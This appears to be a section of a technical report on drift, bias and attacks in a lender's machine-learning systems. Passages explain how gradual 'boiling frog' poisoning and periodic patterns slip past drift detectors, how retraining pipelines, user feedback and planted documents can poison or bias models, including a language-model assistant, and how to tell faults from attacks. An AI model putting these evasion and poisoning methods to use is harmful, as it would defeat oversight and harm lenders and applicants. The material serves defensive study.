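An attacker can avoid alarms by changing the data in small steps, which researchers call a "boiling frog" attack. For example, an attacker who wants large fraudulent loans to look ordinary could shift the mix of applications in one region from small loans to large by two percentage points a week. After 15 weeks, small loans have fallen from 50 to 20 per cent of applications and large loans have risen from 20 to 50 per cent, while medium-sized loans have stayed at 30 per cent. If the lender compares each week with the one before, the stability index never exceeds 0.003. If it compares the final week with the original training data, the index is 0.55.

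The lender needs to compare new data with an old baseline as well, even though weekly retraining makes it tempting to use only the latest training set. The evaluation job offers limited protection, because its test loans come from the same logs and may contain the same poison. The NSA guidance treats slow change as a sign of ordinary drift, so slow poisoning could be mistaken for drift.

Systems that learn without an evaluation step are more exposed to poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026), which tests poisoning of a system that learns continuously from the traffic of connected devices, cites an earlier survey's conclusion that live data is especially risky because it isn't checked offline first. Language models may face a similar risk through user feedback. *AI Integrity* (2026) suggests that attackers could coax a model into subtly biased answers and then give those answers a thumbs up. If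 the developer trains on such ratings, the model could gradually shift without anyone breaking into the developer's systems. The paper argues that this is possible but doesn't describe a known attack.

The evidence on slow attacks is mixed. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) examines a detector for industrial control systems that is periodically retrained on a mixture of old and new readings, and presents such detectors as robust. The old readings probably help because the attacker cannot change them. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) tests a detector that adds up small deviations and flags a suspicious total. In a simulated robot task, it caught 40 per cent of the sequences poisoned by an aggressive attack and wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of clean ones. It was less effective against subtler attacks.

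Detecting drift late may be no better than missing it. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) studied gradual drift in simulated machines with no attacker. If the drift was weak enough, the detectors absorbed it and never raised an alarm. At some higher levels of drift, a simulated hopping robot fell over within about 30 steps, before the detectors had the roughly 50 steps of data they needed. A lender that waits months for defaults could also detect drift too late.

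Tracking drift is also little help against backdoors and other poisoning that leaves test results unchanged, as *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) observes.

Attackers can use a drift detector to get poisoned samples into a model's training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies systems that distinguish malicious programs from harmless ones. The detector ranks new programs by how much they differ from the training data, and human analysts label the most unusual ones, which are added to the next training set. An attacker can upload harmless programs that contain a trigger, hoping that the detector will select them. The analysts correctly label them as harmless, and the retrained classifier may then learn to classify any program with the trigger as harmless. The attack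 succeeds only if the attacker's malware fools the classifier and is not among the 500 programs that the analysts examine.

Adding more poisoned programs sometimes made the attack less successful. One kind of detector had to tell many similar poisoned programs apart, which moved programs with the trigger further from ordinary harmless ones and made them look more suspicious. Very large changes to the malware backfired in a similar way.

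The poison also added less than the high success rates suggest. In one set of tests, the smallest trigger alone fooled an unpoisoned classifier 77.7 per cent of the time, and 1,000 poisoned programs raised this only to 85.5 per cent. The largest trigger worked 100 per cent of the time with or without poisoning. Yang and colleagues also assumed that every program added in retraining came from the attacker, which favours the attack. Their results show that attackers can exploit automatic retraining, but are weaker evidence that the gain justifies the effort.

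### Changes that common detectors cannot see

Some drift escapes detection no matter how much data the operator collects. Most distribution-based detectors compare data from two time windows, such as this week and last week. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) proves exactly which changes this method misses.

Let *f*(*t*) be the share of applications at time *t* that have some property, such as asking for a large loan. The detector sees only the average of *f* over each window. It misses a change if, for every such property, the two averages are equal in every pair of windows it compares. For two neighbouring windows of length *l* that slide forward together, this means

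average of *f* from *t* − *l* to *t* = average of *f* from *t* to *t* + *l*, for every *t*

Sliding both windows forward by a moment adds and removes a little at their ends. For the averages to stay equal,

*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − *l*) = *f*(*t* + *l*) − *f*(*t*)

So *f* must change by the same amount in every period of length *l*. That amount must be zero, because a share between 0 and 1 cannot keep rising or falling for ever. The detector therefore misses a pattern if and only if it repeats every *l*.

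If the lender compares one week with another, it will not detect an established group of fraudsters who apply every Monday, because every seven-day window contains one Monday's fraud. The detector could still flag the week they started, unless they started before the monitoring did or the fraud increased very slowly.

| What the recent window is compared with | Changes that escape |
|---|---|
| The window just before it, of the same length | Any pattern that repeats once per window |
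| A fixed initial period | Any later pattern that repeats once per window and has the same average as the initial period |
| All earlier data | Changes within the initial period, if the share then stays constant at that period's average |

These results assume unlimited data and a detector that updates continuously. A detector that processes data in blocks can also miss a change within a block. In 500 simulated runs of each test, with limited data, the results matched the theory in all but one of the combinations tried. Hinder and colleagues also warn that a detector that checks one feature at a time misses changes in how features occur together. Fraudsters could exploit this by combining high incomes with new bank accounts, provided that neither became more common overall.

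Several detectors with different windows miss fewer changes, because a change goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it. If the lender ran one detector with seven-day windows and another with five-day windows, both would miss a change only if it repeated every seven days and every five days, and therefore every day. The Monday fraud does not repeat daily, so it would show up. However, the five-day detector would also react to ordinary weekends. Hinder and colleagues found the same trade-off when they looked for leaks in a water network. One-day windows flagged the weekends, while one-week windows ignored them and mostly found the leak.

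## Algorithmic bias from data, deployment and attackers

An average over all regions or customers can hide drift in one region or harm to one group of people. A model may treat a group badly from the start because of its training data, or begin to do so when an operator moves it to a cheaper machine.

### Two meanings of bias

In statistics, bias is systematic error, as opposed to random error, which averages out. A model that puts everyone's chance of loan default three percentage points too low is biased in this sense, even if it treats all groups alike. In ordinary speech, bias means unfair treatment, and a model can treat people unfairly without any statistical error. Suppose employers in one region underpay women, who then default more often. If a model predicts those defaults correctly, a lender using it will reject more women because employers underpaid them.

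*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written as guidance for NIST, begins with the statistical definition but warns that it does not cover all the risks. It divides bias by source. *Systemic* bias comes from the practices of institutions, which can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. *Statistical and computational* bias comes from such things as an unrepresentative sample. *Human* bias comes from the mental shortcuts of the people who build a system or act on its results. The NSA guidance on data security repeats the statistical definition without the warning. Its main remedies are representative training data and regular audits of that data. These would do little for the underpaid women, because the data describes them accurately.

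American law distinguishes **disparate treatment**, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, from **disparate impact**, which means applying a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately harms one group. A common test for disparate impact comes from employment law and compares selection rates. If a firm hires 60 per cent of applicants from one group and 45 per cent from another, the ratio is 0.75. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. Schwartz and colleagues note that courts disagree about whether a difference must also be large enough to matter in practice. They add that equal results for groups may not protect a person whom an assessment screens out because of a disability.

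### Three formulas for fairness

The lender cannot avoid bias simply by deleting race and sex from its data, because a model can often infer them from other features. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these features redundant encodings. Researchers therefore compare a model's results between groups. For two groups, *a* and *b*, three common criteria are:

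- **Demographic parity**: Pr(approved | *a*) = Pr(approved | *b*)
- **Equal opportunity**: Pr(approved | *a*, would repay) = Pr(approved | *b*, would repay)
- **Calibration**: Pr(default | score *s*, *a*) = Pr(default | score *s*, *b*) = *s*, for every score *s*

Hardt and colleagues proposed the second, which relaxes **equalised odds**, a stricter rule that also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. They object to demographic parity for two reasons. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and approving unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. And if default rates differ between the groups, even a model that predicted every outcome perfectly would violate it.

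Equal opportunity is also limited because it takes the outcome as given, so it cannot detect when earlier unfairness has made someone a poor risk. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that no test that uses only groups, predictions and outcomes can distinguish certain situations that many people would judge differently.

### Why the criteria conflict

A lender can, by chance, satisfy all three formulas at one cut-off. Suppose 4 per cent of group *a* and 10 per cent of group *b* default. In each group, the model gives three-quarters of the applicants one score and the rest a higher score. The lender approves anyone who scores below 0.10.

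| | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Score of three-quarters of applicants | 0.008 | 0.07 |
| Score of the rest | 0.136 | 0.19 |
| Applicants approved | 75% | 75% |
| Good borrowers approved | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Defaults among approved borrowers | 0.8% | 7% |

The scores are calibrated, and both approval rates match, but approved borrowers in group *b* default almost nine times as often as those in group *a*. According to *Fairness Metrics* (2020), removing that difference while keeping approval rates equal requires the shares of good borrowers approved to be in inverse proportion to the groups' repayment rates. Equal opportunity would then fail. The agreement in the table also depends on the cut-off. If the lender lowered it to 0.05, it would still approve 75 per cent of group *a* but nobody in group *b*.

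When two groups have different default rates, scores cannot be calibrated in each group and also satisfy demographic parity at every cut-off. Parity at every cut-off means that the scores have the same distribution in both groups, and therefore the same average. The average of a calibrated score in each group equals that group's default rate, so the two default rates would have to be equal.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a better-known conflict, between calibration and a form of equalised odds that uses average scores. Let *x* be the average score of people who default and *y* the average score of people who repay, and require both to be the same in the two groups. In a group with default rate *p*, the average score is *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*, and calibration makes this equal to *p*. So

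*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which gives *y* = *p*(1 − *x* + *y*)

The last equation must hold for both groups' values of *p*. If those values differ, both sides must be zero, so *y* = 0 and *x* = 1. The model then predicts perfectly, giving every defaulter a score of 1 and everyone else 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a model can come close to satisfying the conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates (here, the default rates) are nearly equal. The result also applies to scores that people assign by judgement.

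The theorem helped to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. Both findings could be true because the two groups' overall reoffending rates differed.

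Researchers had found similar conflicts among fairness criteria for educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends them to any finite list of criteria. If a model meets every criterion on the list but the two groups' data still differ, it will fail some other criterion of the same kind, even when base rates are equal. The proof treats any difference between the groups' data as possible unfairness, but a lender could reasonably answer that some differences don't matter. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a certificate that a model is "fair", but the lender still has to decide which failures would hurt people.

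A model can also pass the chosen test because the data makes it look fairer than it is. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study in which researchers resampled hiring data to equalise the groups' base rates. The usual measures then indicated parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10 per cent when they used data from an audit study.

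### A compressed replica

An operator can compress a model to run it on a cheaper machine, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits (**quantisation**) or removing some weights (**pruning**). Suppose 10,000 qualified people (those who would repay) apply to the lender, 9,000 from a majority and 1,000 from a minority.

| | Full model | Compressed replica |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified majority applicants approved | 8,100 (90%) | 8,055 (89.5%) |
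| Qualified minority applicants approved | 880 (88%) | 780 (78%) |
| All qualified applicants approved | 8,980 (89.8%) | 8,835 (88.35%) |
| Gap between the groups | 2 points | 11.5 points |

The overall rate falls by 1.45 percentage points, too little to trigger a monitor set to react to a five-point fall. The minority makes up a tenth of the applicants but receives 100 of the 145 additional rejections. The four-fifths rule would not raise an alarm either if the lender applied it to these rates, since 78 / 89.5 is about 0.87, above the 0.8 threshold.

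This could also happen on a single server if the lender compressed its only copy of the model. With 12 replicas, the problem is easier to miss. If one replica is compressed and each replica gets an equal share of both groups' applications, the overall gap is 2.8 points. If all four replicas in one region are compressed, the gap is 5.2 points overall but still 11.5 in that region. The lender's log records the model's version and region, but if the compressed file keeps the old version number, nobody can tell its decisions from those of the other replicas in its region.

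Running different copies of a model in different regions can create a gap between groups even when each copy treats them equally. Suppose a lender's compressed model approves 80 per cent of qualified applicants from either group, and its full model approves 90 per cent. The compressed model serves a region with 60 per cent of the minority's applicants and 20 per cent of the majority's, and the full model serves everyone else. Overall, the lender then approves 84 per cent of qualified minority applicants and 88 per cent of qualified majority applicants. The gap comes entirely from where the lender put the cheaper machines that run the compressed model, and it could not arise this way if one copy served every region.

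Loan outcomes will not reveal the extra rejections, because the lender can observe defaults only among approved borrowers. *Fairness Metrics* suggests that criteria based on those defaults are easier to check in practice, but they leave out good borrowers whom the compressed replica rejects. A better check is to run both models on the same past applications and count how many decisions change for each group. This does not require loan outcomes, but it does require enough minority applicants. With 20 of them, an approval rate near 88 per cent varies by about seven percentage points from chance alone, compared with about one point for 1,000.

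The approval rates here are invented, and real compression might do far less damage or more. Researchers have studied how compression affects different groups since at least 2020. One plausible cause of uneven harm is that a small error in a score changes the decision only for people near the cut-off, and a larger share of a minority group may be there. A study of computer hardware found a similar pattern.

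### The same training on different GPUs

In *On The Fairness Impacts of Hardware Selection in Machine Learning*, Nelaturu, Ravichandran and colleagues (2023) trained image-recognition models on four types of NVIDIA GPU. They changed only the GPU, keeping the data, its order, the software versions and the random seeds the same. Different GPUs round and order their arithmetic differently, and over thousands of training steps those tiny differences can lead to different models.

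For each group, the researchers measured the largest change in the model's loss (the average error measure used in training) when they switched from a reference GPU to another. In a collection of faces labelled by ethnicity, the change was 0.034 for the largest category, White, and 0.122 for the smallest, Others. In a collection of celebrity photographs, it was 0.025 for women without blond hair and 0.23 for blond men, who were much rarer. When the researchers removed four-fifths of the ships from a balanced set of ordinary images, the change for ships rose from 0.017 to 0.046.

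They explain this with an upper limit on the change in a group's loss:

change ≤ *gr* + ½*cr*² + a small remainder

Here *r* is the largest distance between the reference model's parameters and those of a model trained on another GPU, *g* is the steepness of the group's loss at the reference model's parameters, and *c* is the sharpest curvature of that loss. Training stops where the total loss is flat, and a large group dominates the total. A small group's loss can therefore still be steep there, so a slight change in the parameters affects that group's results more. In the face collection, *g* was 0.05 for White and 1.07 for Others. If *r* were 0.1, the first term would be 0.005 for White and 0.107 for Others. The curvature tends to be greater for groups whose members lie closer to the model's decision boundary.

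The limit depends on how far the parameters move, regardless of the cause. Rounding the weights to compress a model also moves them, so the limit may help explain why compression harms some groups more than others. However, Nelaturu and colleagues tested only changes of training hardware. They warn that running a model on different hardware could also reduce its performance for some groups, but they did not show this experimentally.

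The effects on accuracy were modest. In two of the collections, accuracy varied more between GPUs for some groups than for others, by at most 1.9 and 2.3 percentage points. Adding a training penalty that kept all groups at a similar average distance from the decision boundary reduced these differences to about 0.8 and 0.9 points. The groups were the categories that the models were learning to recognise, so a lending model, which predicts default rather than ethnicity, may behave differently.

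Still, cloud scheduling can add the risk the study describes. If the orchestrator runs the lender's weekly training job on whichever GPU is free, minority applicants' results may vary more from week to week than the majority's. Always training on the same machine would avoid this source of variation, although that machine might produce a worse model for the minority.

### Bias that spreads through federated learning

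In federated learning, one party's bias can spread to the others through the combined model. Chang and Shokri (2023) tested this in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, using American census records divided among 51 parties, one for each state and Puerto Rico. Each party trained on 1,000 records. They also divided celebrity photographs at random among several parties. For each task, they compared the results when parties trained alone, pooled their data, or used federated averaging.

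They measured the gap in equalised odds. Among people with the same true outcome, this is the largest difference between groups in the share who get a favourable prediction. It ranges from 0, meaning no gap, to 1. The table gives the average over the parties, each tested on its own population.

| Prediction and groups compared | Each party alone | Pooled data | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
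| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Health coverage, by sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Health coverage, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Age from a photograph, by sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

For income, joining the federation raised the parties' average accuracy from 73.8 to 78.5 per cent, while the gap between the sexes grew by 35 per cent. A party that checked only accuracy would have missed the wider gap. But federated learning narrowed all four gaps for health coverage and employment, so it does not always make bias worse.

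The comparison with pooled data shows how much of the change came from keeping the data apart. Federated training was clearly worse than pooling for the photographs. For income by sex, more than half of the increase also appeared with pooled data, and the pooled result varied by about 0.03 between runs, so the remaining difference could be due to chance. Federated training did as well as pooling or slightly better in the health and employment tests.

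The averages also hide differences between parties. In the income task, the parties with the most biased models of their own generally got a fairer model from the federation, while those with the least biased got a less fair one. In each round, the most biased party's training made the shared model depend more on sex. The least biased party's training reduced that dependence, but averaging with the others brought it back. If the records of the lender's four partners in its fraud model led them to suspect women more than men, the lender could import that bias without seeing those records.

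Chang and Shokri traced much of the bias to 104 of the model's 1,792 parameters, the ones applied directly to the sex feature. Multiplying these by 0.1 in the trained model reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This repair was easy because the model received each person's sex as an input. Many lenders are not allowed to use sex as an input, and a model that infers it from other features could spread the bias over many more parameters.

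### One model behind many services

If many organisations use the same model, they can all make the same mistake about the same person, a problem researchers call algorithmic monoculture.

Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 12 per cent of qualified minority applicants, as the full model did in the compression example. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same person is 0.12⁵, or about one in 40,000. If all five rent the same model, give it the same features and use the same cut-off, they all reject the same 12 per cent, who cannot borrow from any of them. Each lender's approval rates are the same in both cases, so no lender could detect the difference by auditing itself.

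Real lenders fall in between, because separate models often learn from the same credit records and make related errors. A shared model may also be more accurate than anything a small lender could build. If five separate models each wrongly rejected 20 per cent of applicants, people would face more rejections, but with independent errors only about three in 10,000 would be rejected by all five. Whether that is better depends on how easily people can try again. It might be for loans, since a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, but a patient might prefer one diagnosis from a more accurate model to five from less accurate ones.

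Monoculture arises when lenders use the same supplier, and it would remain even if each lender ran its copy of the model on a single machine. Replicas in a cloud system have the same effect on a smaller scale, because a rejected applicant gains nothing by trying another region with an identical model. The lender should not add random differences between replicas to give people a second chance, because two identical applicants could then get different answers for no defensible reason. An appeal to a person who can look at other evidence would be fairer.

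### Bias as an attacker's aim

Someone could also create bias deliberately, to harm or favour a group or to get a competitor into trouble with regulators. The NSA guidance lists statistical bias among the risks of maliciously modified data, although the causes it mentions, such as poor sampling, are mostly accidental. An attacker who can edit the lender's records could produce a large disparity with few changes.

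Suppose the lender trains on 10,000 past loans, of which 1,000 went to minority borrowers. In both groups, 5 per cent defaulted. An intruder relabels 50 of the 950 minority loans that borrowers repaid, chosen at random, as defaults. That is 0.5 per cent of the records, and it raises the overall default rate only from 5 to 5.5 per cent. But if the model can infer who belongs to the minority and fits the altered data closely, it will give a minority applicant whose true chance of default is *p* a score of

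*p* + (1 − *p*) × 50/950

An applicant who should have scored 0.07 now scores about 0.12, and the lender rejects her. The change has the same effect as lowering the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.05 for the minority alone. If a fifth of minority applicants have a true chance of default between 0.05 and 0.10, the minority's approval rate falls by 20 percentage points. If the minority makes up a tenth of all applicants, the lender's overall approval rate falls by only two percentage points.

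If the intruder also relabelled the evaluation job's test loans in the same proportion, the poisoned model would appear well calibrated for both groups. But the attack depends on access to the log store.

In federated learning, a dishonest lender could send biased updates without breaking into any system. The bias in Chang and Shokri's experiments came from ordinary records, and they did not study deliberate attacks, but one of their tests shows how much a small part of a model can affect its bias. Multiplying the 104 parameters tied to sex by 10 raised the gap in equalised odds from 0.198 to 0.96, nearly the maximum. Accuracy fell from 78.5 to 67 per cent, which an operator would probably notice, so an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have to make a smaller change. The test altered the finished model, which is closer to tampering with a model file than to poisoning a round of training,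 so a hash check on the file would detect such a change.

An attacker can also bias a language model's answers by planting text. Graf and colleagues used planted web comments to make models favour one car maker over another. Their experiment suggests that similar comments could turn a model against a group of people, though they tested only preferences between companies. An attacker who could add documents to the lender's vector database would not need to change the model. A false passage about lending in one neighbourhood might lead the assistant to discourage residents, while its answers to everyone else stayed the same. The lender could check for this by asking the assistant the same questions on behalf of customers who differ only in their address.

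## Telling drift, bias and faults apart from attacks

Suppose the lender's test of different addresses shows that its assistant discourages people in one neighbourhood. The test doesn't show why. An attacker may have planted a false passage in the vector database, or an employee may have forgotten to remove an old lending policy. The lender needs to know which, because deleting an old policy fixes the problem, but an attacker whose passage is deleted can plant another.

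### Whether drift and bias are security threats

Government bodies disagree about whether drift and bias belong to security. Joint guidance from the NSA and its partners names drift, the data supply chain and maliciously modified data as three main risks to data security, and discusses statistical bias under the last of these. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Presentation*, a set of slides about planned cybersecurity guidelines, lists model drift among the challenges in protecting a company's AI.

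One reason to agree with them is that some models are used for security, and a worse model lets more attackers through. The NSA guidance gives the example of an anti-virus product that encounters a new type of malware. Drift can help attackers even when they change nothing. Suppose honest customers start to look more like fraudsters, and the lender makes its fraud model less strict to avoid rejecting them. If the model used to catch 90 of every 100 fraudulent applications and now catches 70, three times as many get through.

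Drift and bias can also be the first visible signs of an attack. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a software security non-profit, lists a malfunctioning model as a sign of a possible incident and suggests continuous validation and bias tests to detect such malfunctions. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Hidden Security Threats Lurking in Your Machine Learning Pipeline* (2025) notes that traditional security tools cannot interpret these measures, and that staff may attribute an attacker's damage to natural drift.

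The main objection to treating drift and bias as security threats is that they usually need no attacker. If interest rates rise and the scoring model gets worse, nobody has read, altered or blocked anything without permission. A search for intruders would also miss bias that arose because employers underpaid women. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists security and fairness as separate qualities of a trustworthy system. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* that the framework covers the responsible use of AI in general and refers readers to other frameworks for cybersecurity. The draft whitepaper on cloud-native AI security excludes ethics from its scope.

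A fraud model that gets worse because fraudsters adapt to it is undergoing both drift and an attack, because its performance is falling and an adversary is causing the fall. Sethi and Kantardzic call this a special kind of concept drift. The fraudsters only submit applications through the public form, without breaking into any system, and the damage shows up in the lender's drift figures.

Bias can overlap with attacks in the same way. If the fraud model underestimates the risk of fraud by applicants over 60, that may be an accident of its training data, but fraudsters who notice it will claim to be over 60.

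Drift or bias is best called a security matter when someone caused it on purpose or when it weakens a model that keeps attackers out. Otherwise it is a problem of quality or fairness, though it may still do more harm than a break-in. The lender often cannot tell which kind of problem it has until it finds the cause.

### Sudden and gradual changes

The NSA guidance offers a rule for finding the cause. If a change is slow and gradual, drift is more likely. If it is abrupt and dramatic, an attack is more likely, because attackers often want quick, large effects. Four cases go against the rule:

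- *A changed unit.* The guidance's own list of causes of drift includes a data pipeline that switches from miles to kilometres. A 10-mile commute becomes 16.1 overnight, and every other distance in the data grows by the same factor.
- *A serving bug.* Misrouting of requests to Claude rose sharply after a routine load-balancing change at Anthropic, without any attacker.
- *Gradual poisoning.* An attacker can shift the mix of loan applications by two percentage points a week, slowly enough to look like drift.
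- *A sudden real event.* If a large employer closes a factory, thousands of the lender's customers may lose their income on the same day.

| Case | Speed | Actual cause | What the rule suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles become kilometres | Abrupt | Fault | Attack |
| Serving bug | Abrupt | Fault | Attack |
| Gradual poisoning | Gradual | Attack | Drift |
| Factory closure | Abrupt | Change in the world | Attack |

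A model's performance can also drop suddenly on real data. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel. In one week its performance dropped sharply and the share of customers who left nearly doubled from the week before. The drop occurred even without the simulated faults that the researchers had added to the data, and they did not establish its cause.

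A change can also have two causes at once. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that an attacker can poison data during a genuine drift. A rule that labels each change as either drift or an attack will then miss one of the causes.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) seems to avoid this mistake. The law firm Ashurst explains that monitoring under the code can reveal changes that affect security, "either sudden or gradual".

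The NSA's rule concerns only what is more likely, so four counterexamples do not refute it. An attacker who replaces a model file may well cause an abrupt change. But the rule may be of little use even if most attacks are abrupt and most harmless changes are gradual.

### One attack in 500 alarms

Suppose one drift alarm in 500 comes from an attack. Suppose also that 80 per cent of attacks are abrupt, but only 20 per cent of harmless changes are. ("Harmless" here means only that nobody intended harm.) Out of 100,000 alarms, the lender would get:

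| | Abrupt | Gradual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless changes | 19,960 | 79,840 | 99,800 |

Only 160 of the 20,120 abrupt alarms are attacks, or about 0.8 per cent. That is four times the rate for all alarms, so abruptness is some evidence of an attack. But if the lender gets ten alarms a week, it will investigate about 100 abrupt ones a year and find, on average, less than one attack.

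These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the first one. If one alarm in 20 came from an attack, about 17 per cent of abrupt alarms would come from attacks. The answer also assumes that attackers ignore a published rule. If they slowed down until only 20 per cent of attacks were abrupt, an abrupt alarm would be no more likely than a gradual one to come from an attack.

Other drift signals are ambiguous too. VentureBeat's *Five signs data drift is already undermining your security models* gives the example of a fraud model that suddenly flags 5 per cent of transactions instead of 1 per cent. The cause could be a new type of attack or a change in how honest customers behave. According to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running AI systems, statistical drift tests often reveal little about causes. Poorly explained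 alerts also contribute to alert fatigue, in which staff stop taking alarms seriously.

The lender can work out how much a sign is worth from this formula:

odds of attack after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of attacks with the sign / share of harmless changes with the sign)

An abrupt change multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.80/0.20, or 4. At a starting rate of one attack in 500, a sign would have to multiply the odds by 499 to make an attack as likely as not. An unexplained change to a model file would multiply them by 500 if it occurred in half of all attacks and in one harmless change in 1,000. An alarm with both signs would be an attack about 80 per cent of the time, provided that neither sign makes the other more likely among attacks or among harmless changes. The lender should therefore look for signs that harmless changes hardly ever cause.

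### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Leest and colleagues measured what happens when engineers assume the wrong cause. In their streaming example, the records show customers listening less. Customers may really be listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or a join, the step that combines two database tables, may have failed and recorded zero activity for people who still listen every day. The records may look the same in both cases.

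The researchers compared two existing methods of estimating a model's performance before the outcomes are known. Importance weighting gives more weight to old cases with known outcomes that resemble the new ones, which makes sense if the population has changed. Optimal transport matches each new case with old ones and uses their outcomes, which makes sense if only the way the data is recorded has changed. The table gives each method's average error in estimating the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the people who will cancel and raises few false alarms.

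| What really changed | Error if engineers assume no change | Error with importance weighting | Error with optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed join recorded zeros | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right, but otherwise its estimate was worse than if the engineers had assumed nothing had changed.

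Leest and colleagues then tried to reproduce both kinds of change on old data with known outcomes. One test used American loans issued between 2007 and 2018, with simulated faults such as changed scales and mislabelled categories. When they assumed no change, their estimates of the model's accuracy were off by an average of 8.6 percentage points. The combined method reduced this error to 1.4 points, but it did not improve estimates of the F1 score, where the errors were 3.3 points assuming no change and 3.4 with the combined method.

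The researchers made the main tests easier by specifying to the method which faults they had introduced. When they introduced four faults at once and specified only some of them, the errors were larger. The results are good evidence that separating pipeline faults from changes in the population is worthwhile, but they do not measure how well anyone can recognise an attack, because the researchers simulated only accidents.

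The size of a change was a poor guide to its importance. In one week of the streaming example, a failed join affected a large share of customer profiles, but repairing it would have barely improved the model. Three weeks later, the most valuable repair by far was correcting a changed monetary unit, a fault similar to the switch from miles to kilometres.

### An order for the checks

In *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed three questions for engineers to ask in order. Which part of the system did the change come from? Which component within that part could have caused it? If none did, can a change in the outside world explain it? They outlined the method but did not test it. Megas and colleagues tell organisations to set criteria for sorting and confirming AI-related incidents, but leave the choice of criteria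 to each organisation.

The lender could start with the fastest checks:

1. *Save the evidence.* Copy the logs, model files and settings from suspicious replicas before the orchestrator replaces them.
2. *Check the files.* Compare the hashes of the model, container image and settings on every replica with the release records. If any differ, tell the security team at once, since the cause is either a failed release or tampering.
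3. *Replay fixed inputs.* Send a set of old applications, with their features already attached, to every replica and compare the scores with the recorded ones. Then send the same applications through the whole system without their features. If only the second test gives different scores, the fault lies before the model, perhaps in the feature store.
4. *Compare regions and hardware.* See whether the change affects one region, one type of processor or everything, and whether it began when somebody released an update.
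5. *Trace the changed data.* Find out which program, employee, partner or group of applicants supplied it.
6. *Measure errors for each group.* See who gained from the errors and who lost.
7. *Look for an outside cause.* If nothing explains the change, record the cause as undetermined and keep the evidence.

The file checks and replays can take only minutes, but they can miss a backdoor from poisoned training data. The replay is most informative for the scoring model, which should give almost the same score every time. The assistant's answers vary by chance, so the lender would have to compare many of them.

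In a distributed system, if one region's feature store develops a fault, the other two regions show what the data should look like. A lender with one server can compare new data only with its own past data. However, a flood or factory closure can also affect a single region, so a local change isn't always a fault.

To trace changed data, the lender can check whether a change in the mix of applicants explains it. Suppose half the applicants are under 30 and have missed two payments on average, while the rest have missed one. The overall average is 1.5. If it rises to 1.8, there are at least two possible explanations:

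- Under-30s now make up 80 per cent of applicants, and neither group's average has changed. The mix explains the whole rise, because 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8.
- The mix is the same as before, but under-30s now average 2.6 missed payments. Either they really are missing more, or the feature store is counting them differently.

Leest and colleagues suggest automating this comparison across a map of the whole system. Software would swap old and new versions of each step to measure how much of the change that step accounts for. Their method can also return "cannot determine" when the change might come from an undetected fault or an unrecorded outside influence.

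Tracing is easier if the lender has kept good records. The NSA guidance recommends a signed log of data changes that people can add to but not alter, with each revision signed by whoever made it. If the database fails its certificate check before training, the lender should stop the training and audit the data. But the lender cannot infer intent from even perfect records. In federated learning, the lender knows which partner sent an unusual update, but that partner may just have unusual customers. *KeTS* (2025) describes a lack of methods for separating malicious participants from honest outliers when participants' data differ widely, and proposes one.

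The lender should measure errors for each group regularly, even when no drift alarm has sounded. In *FMMO* (2026), a detector that examined one feature at a time missed a subtle change in people's ages that increased the model's false positives. Errors that mostly benefit a few accounts suggest an attack, while errors that hurt one group and benefit nobody in particular are more likely to come from bias or a fault.

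### Two alarms at the lender

One morning, the approval rate in one of the lender's regions is 50 per cent, down from 75 per cent the day before. By the NSA's rule, this looks like an attack. But all the hashes match, and all 12 replicas give 200 old applications their usual scores when the features are sent with them. When the lender sends the same applications through the whole system without their features, the region's feature store returns incomes exactly one-twelfth of the recorded ones.

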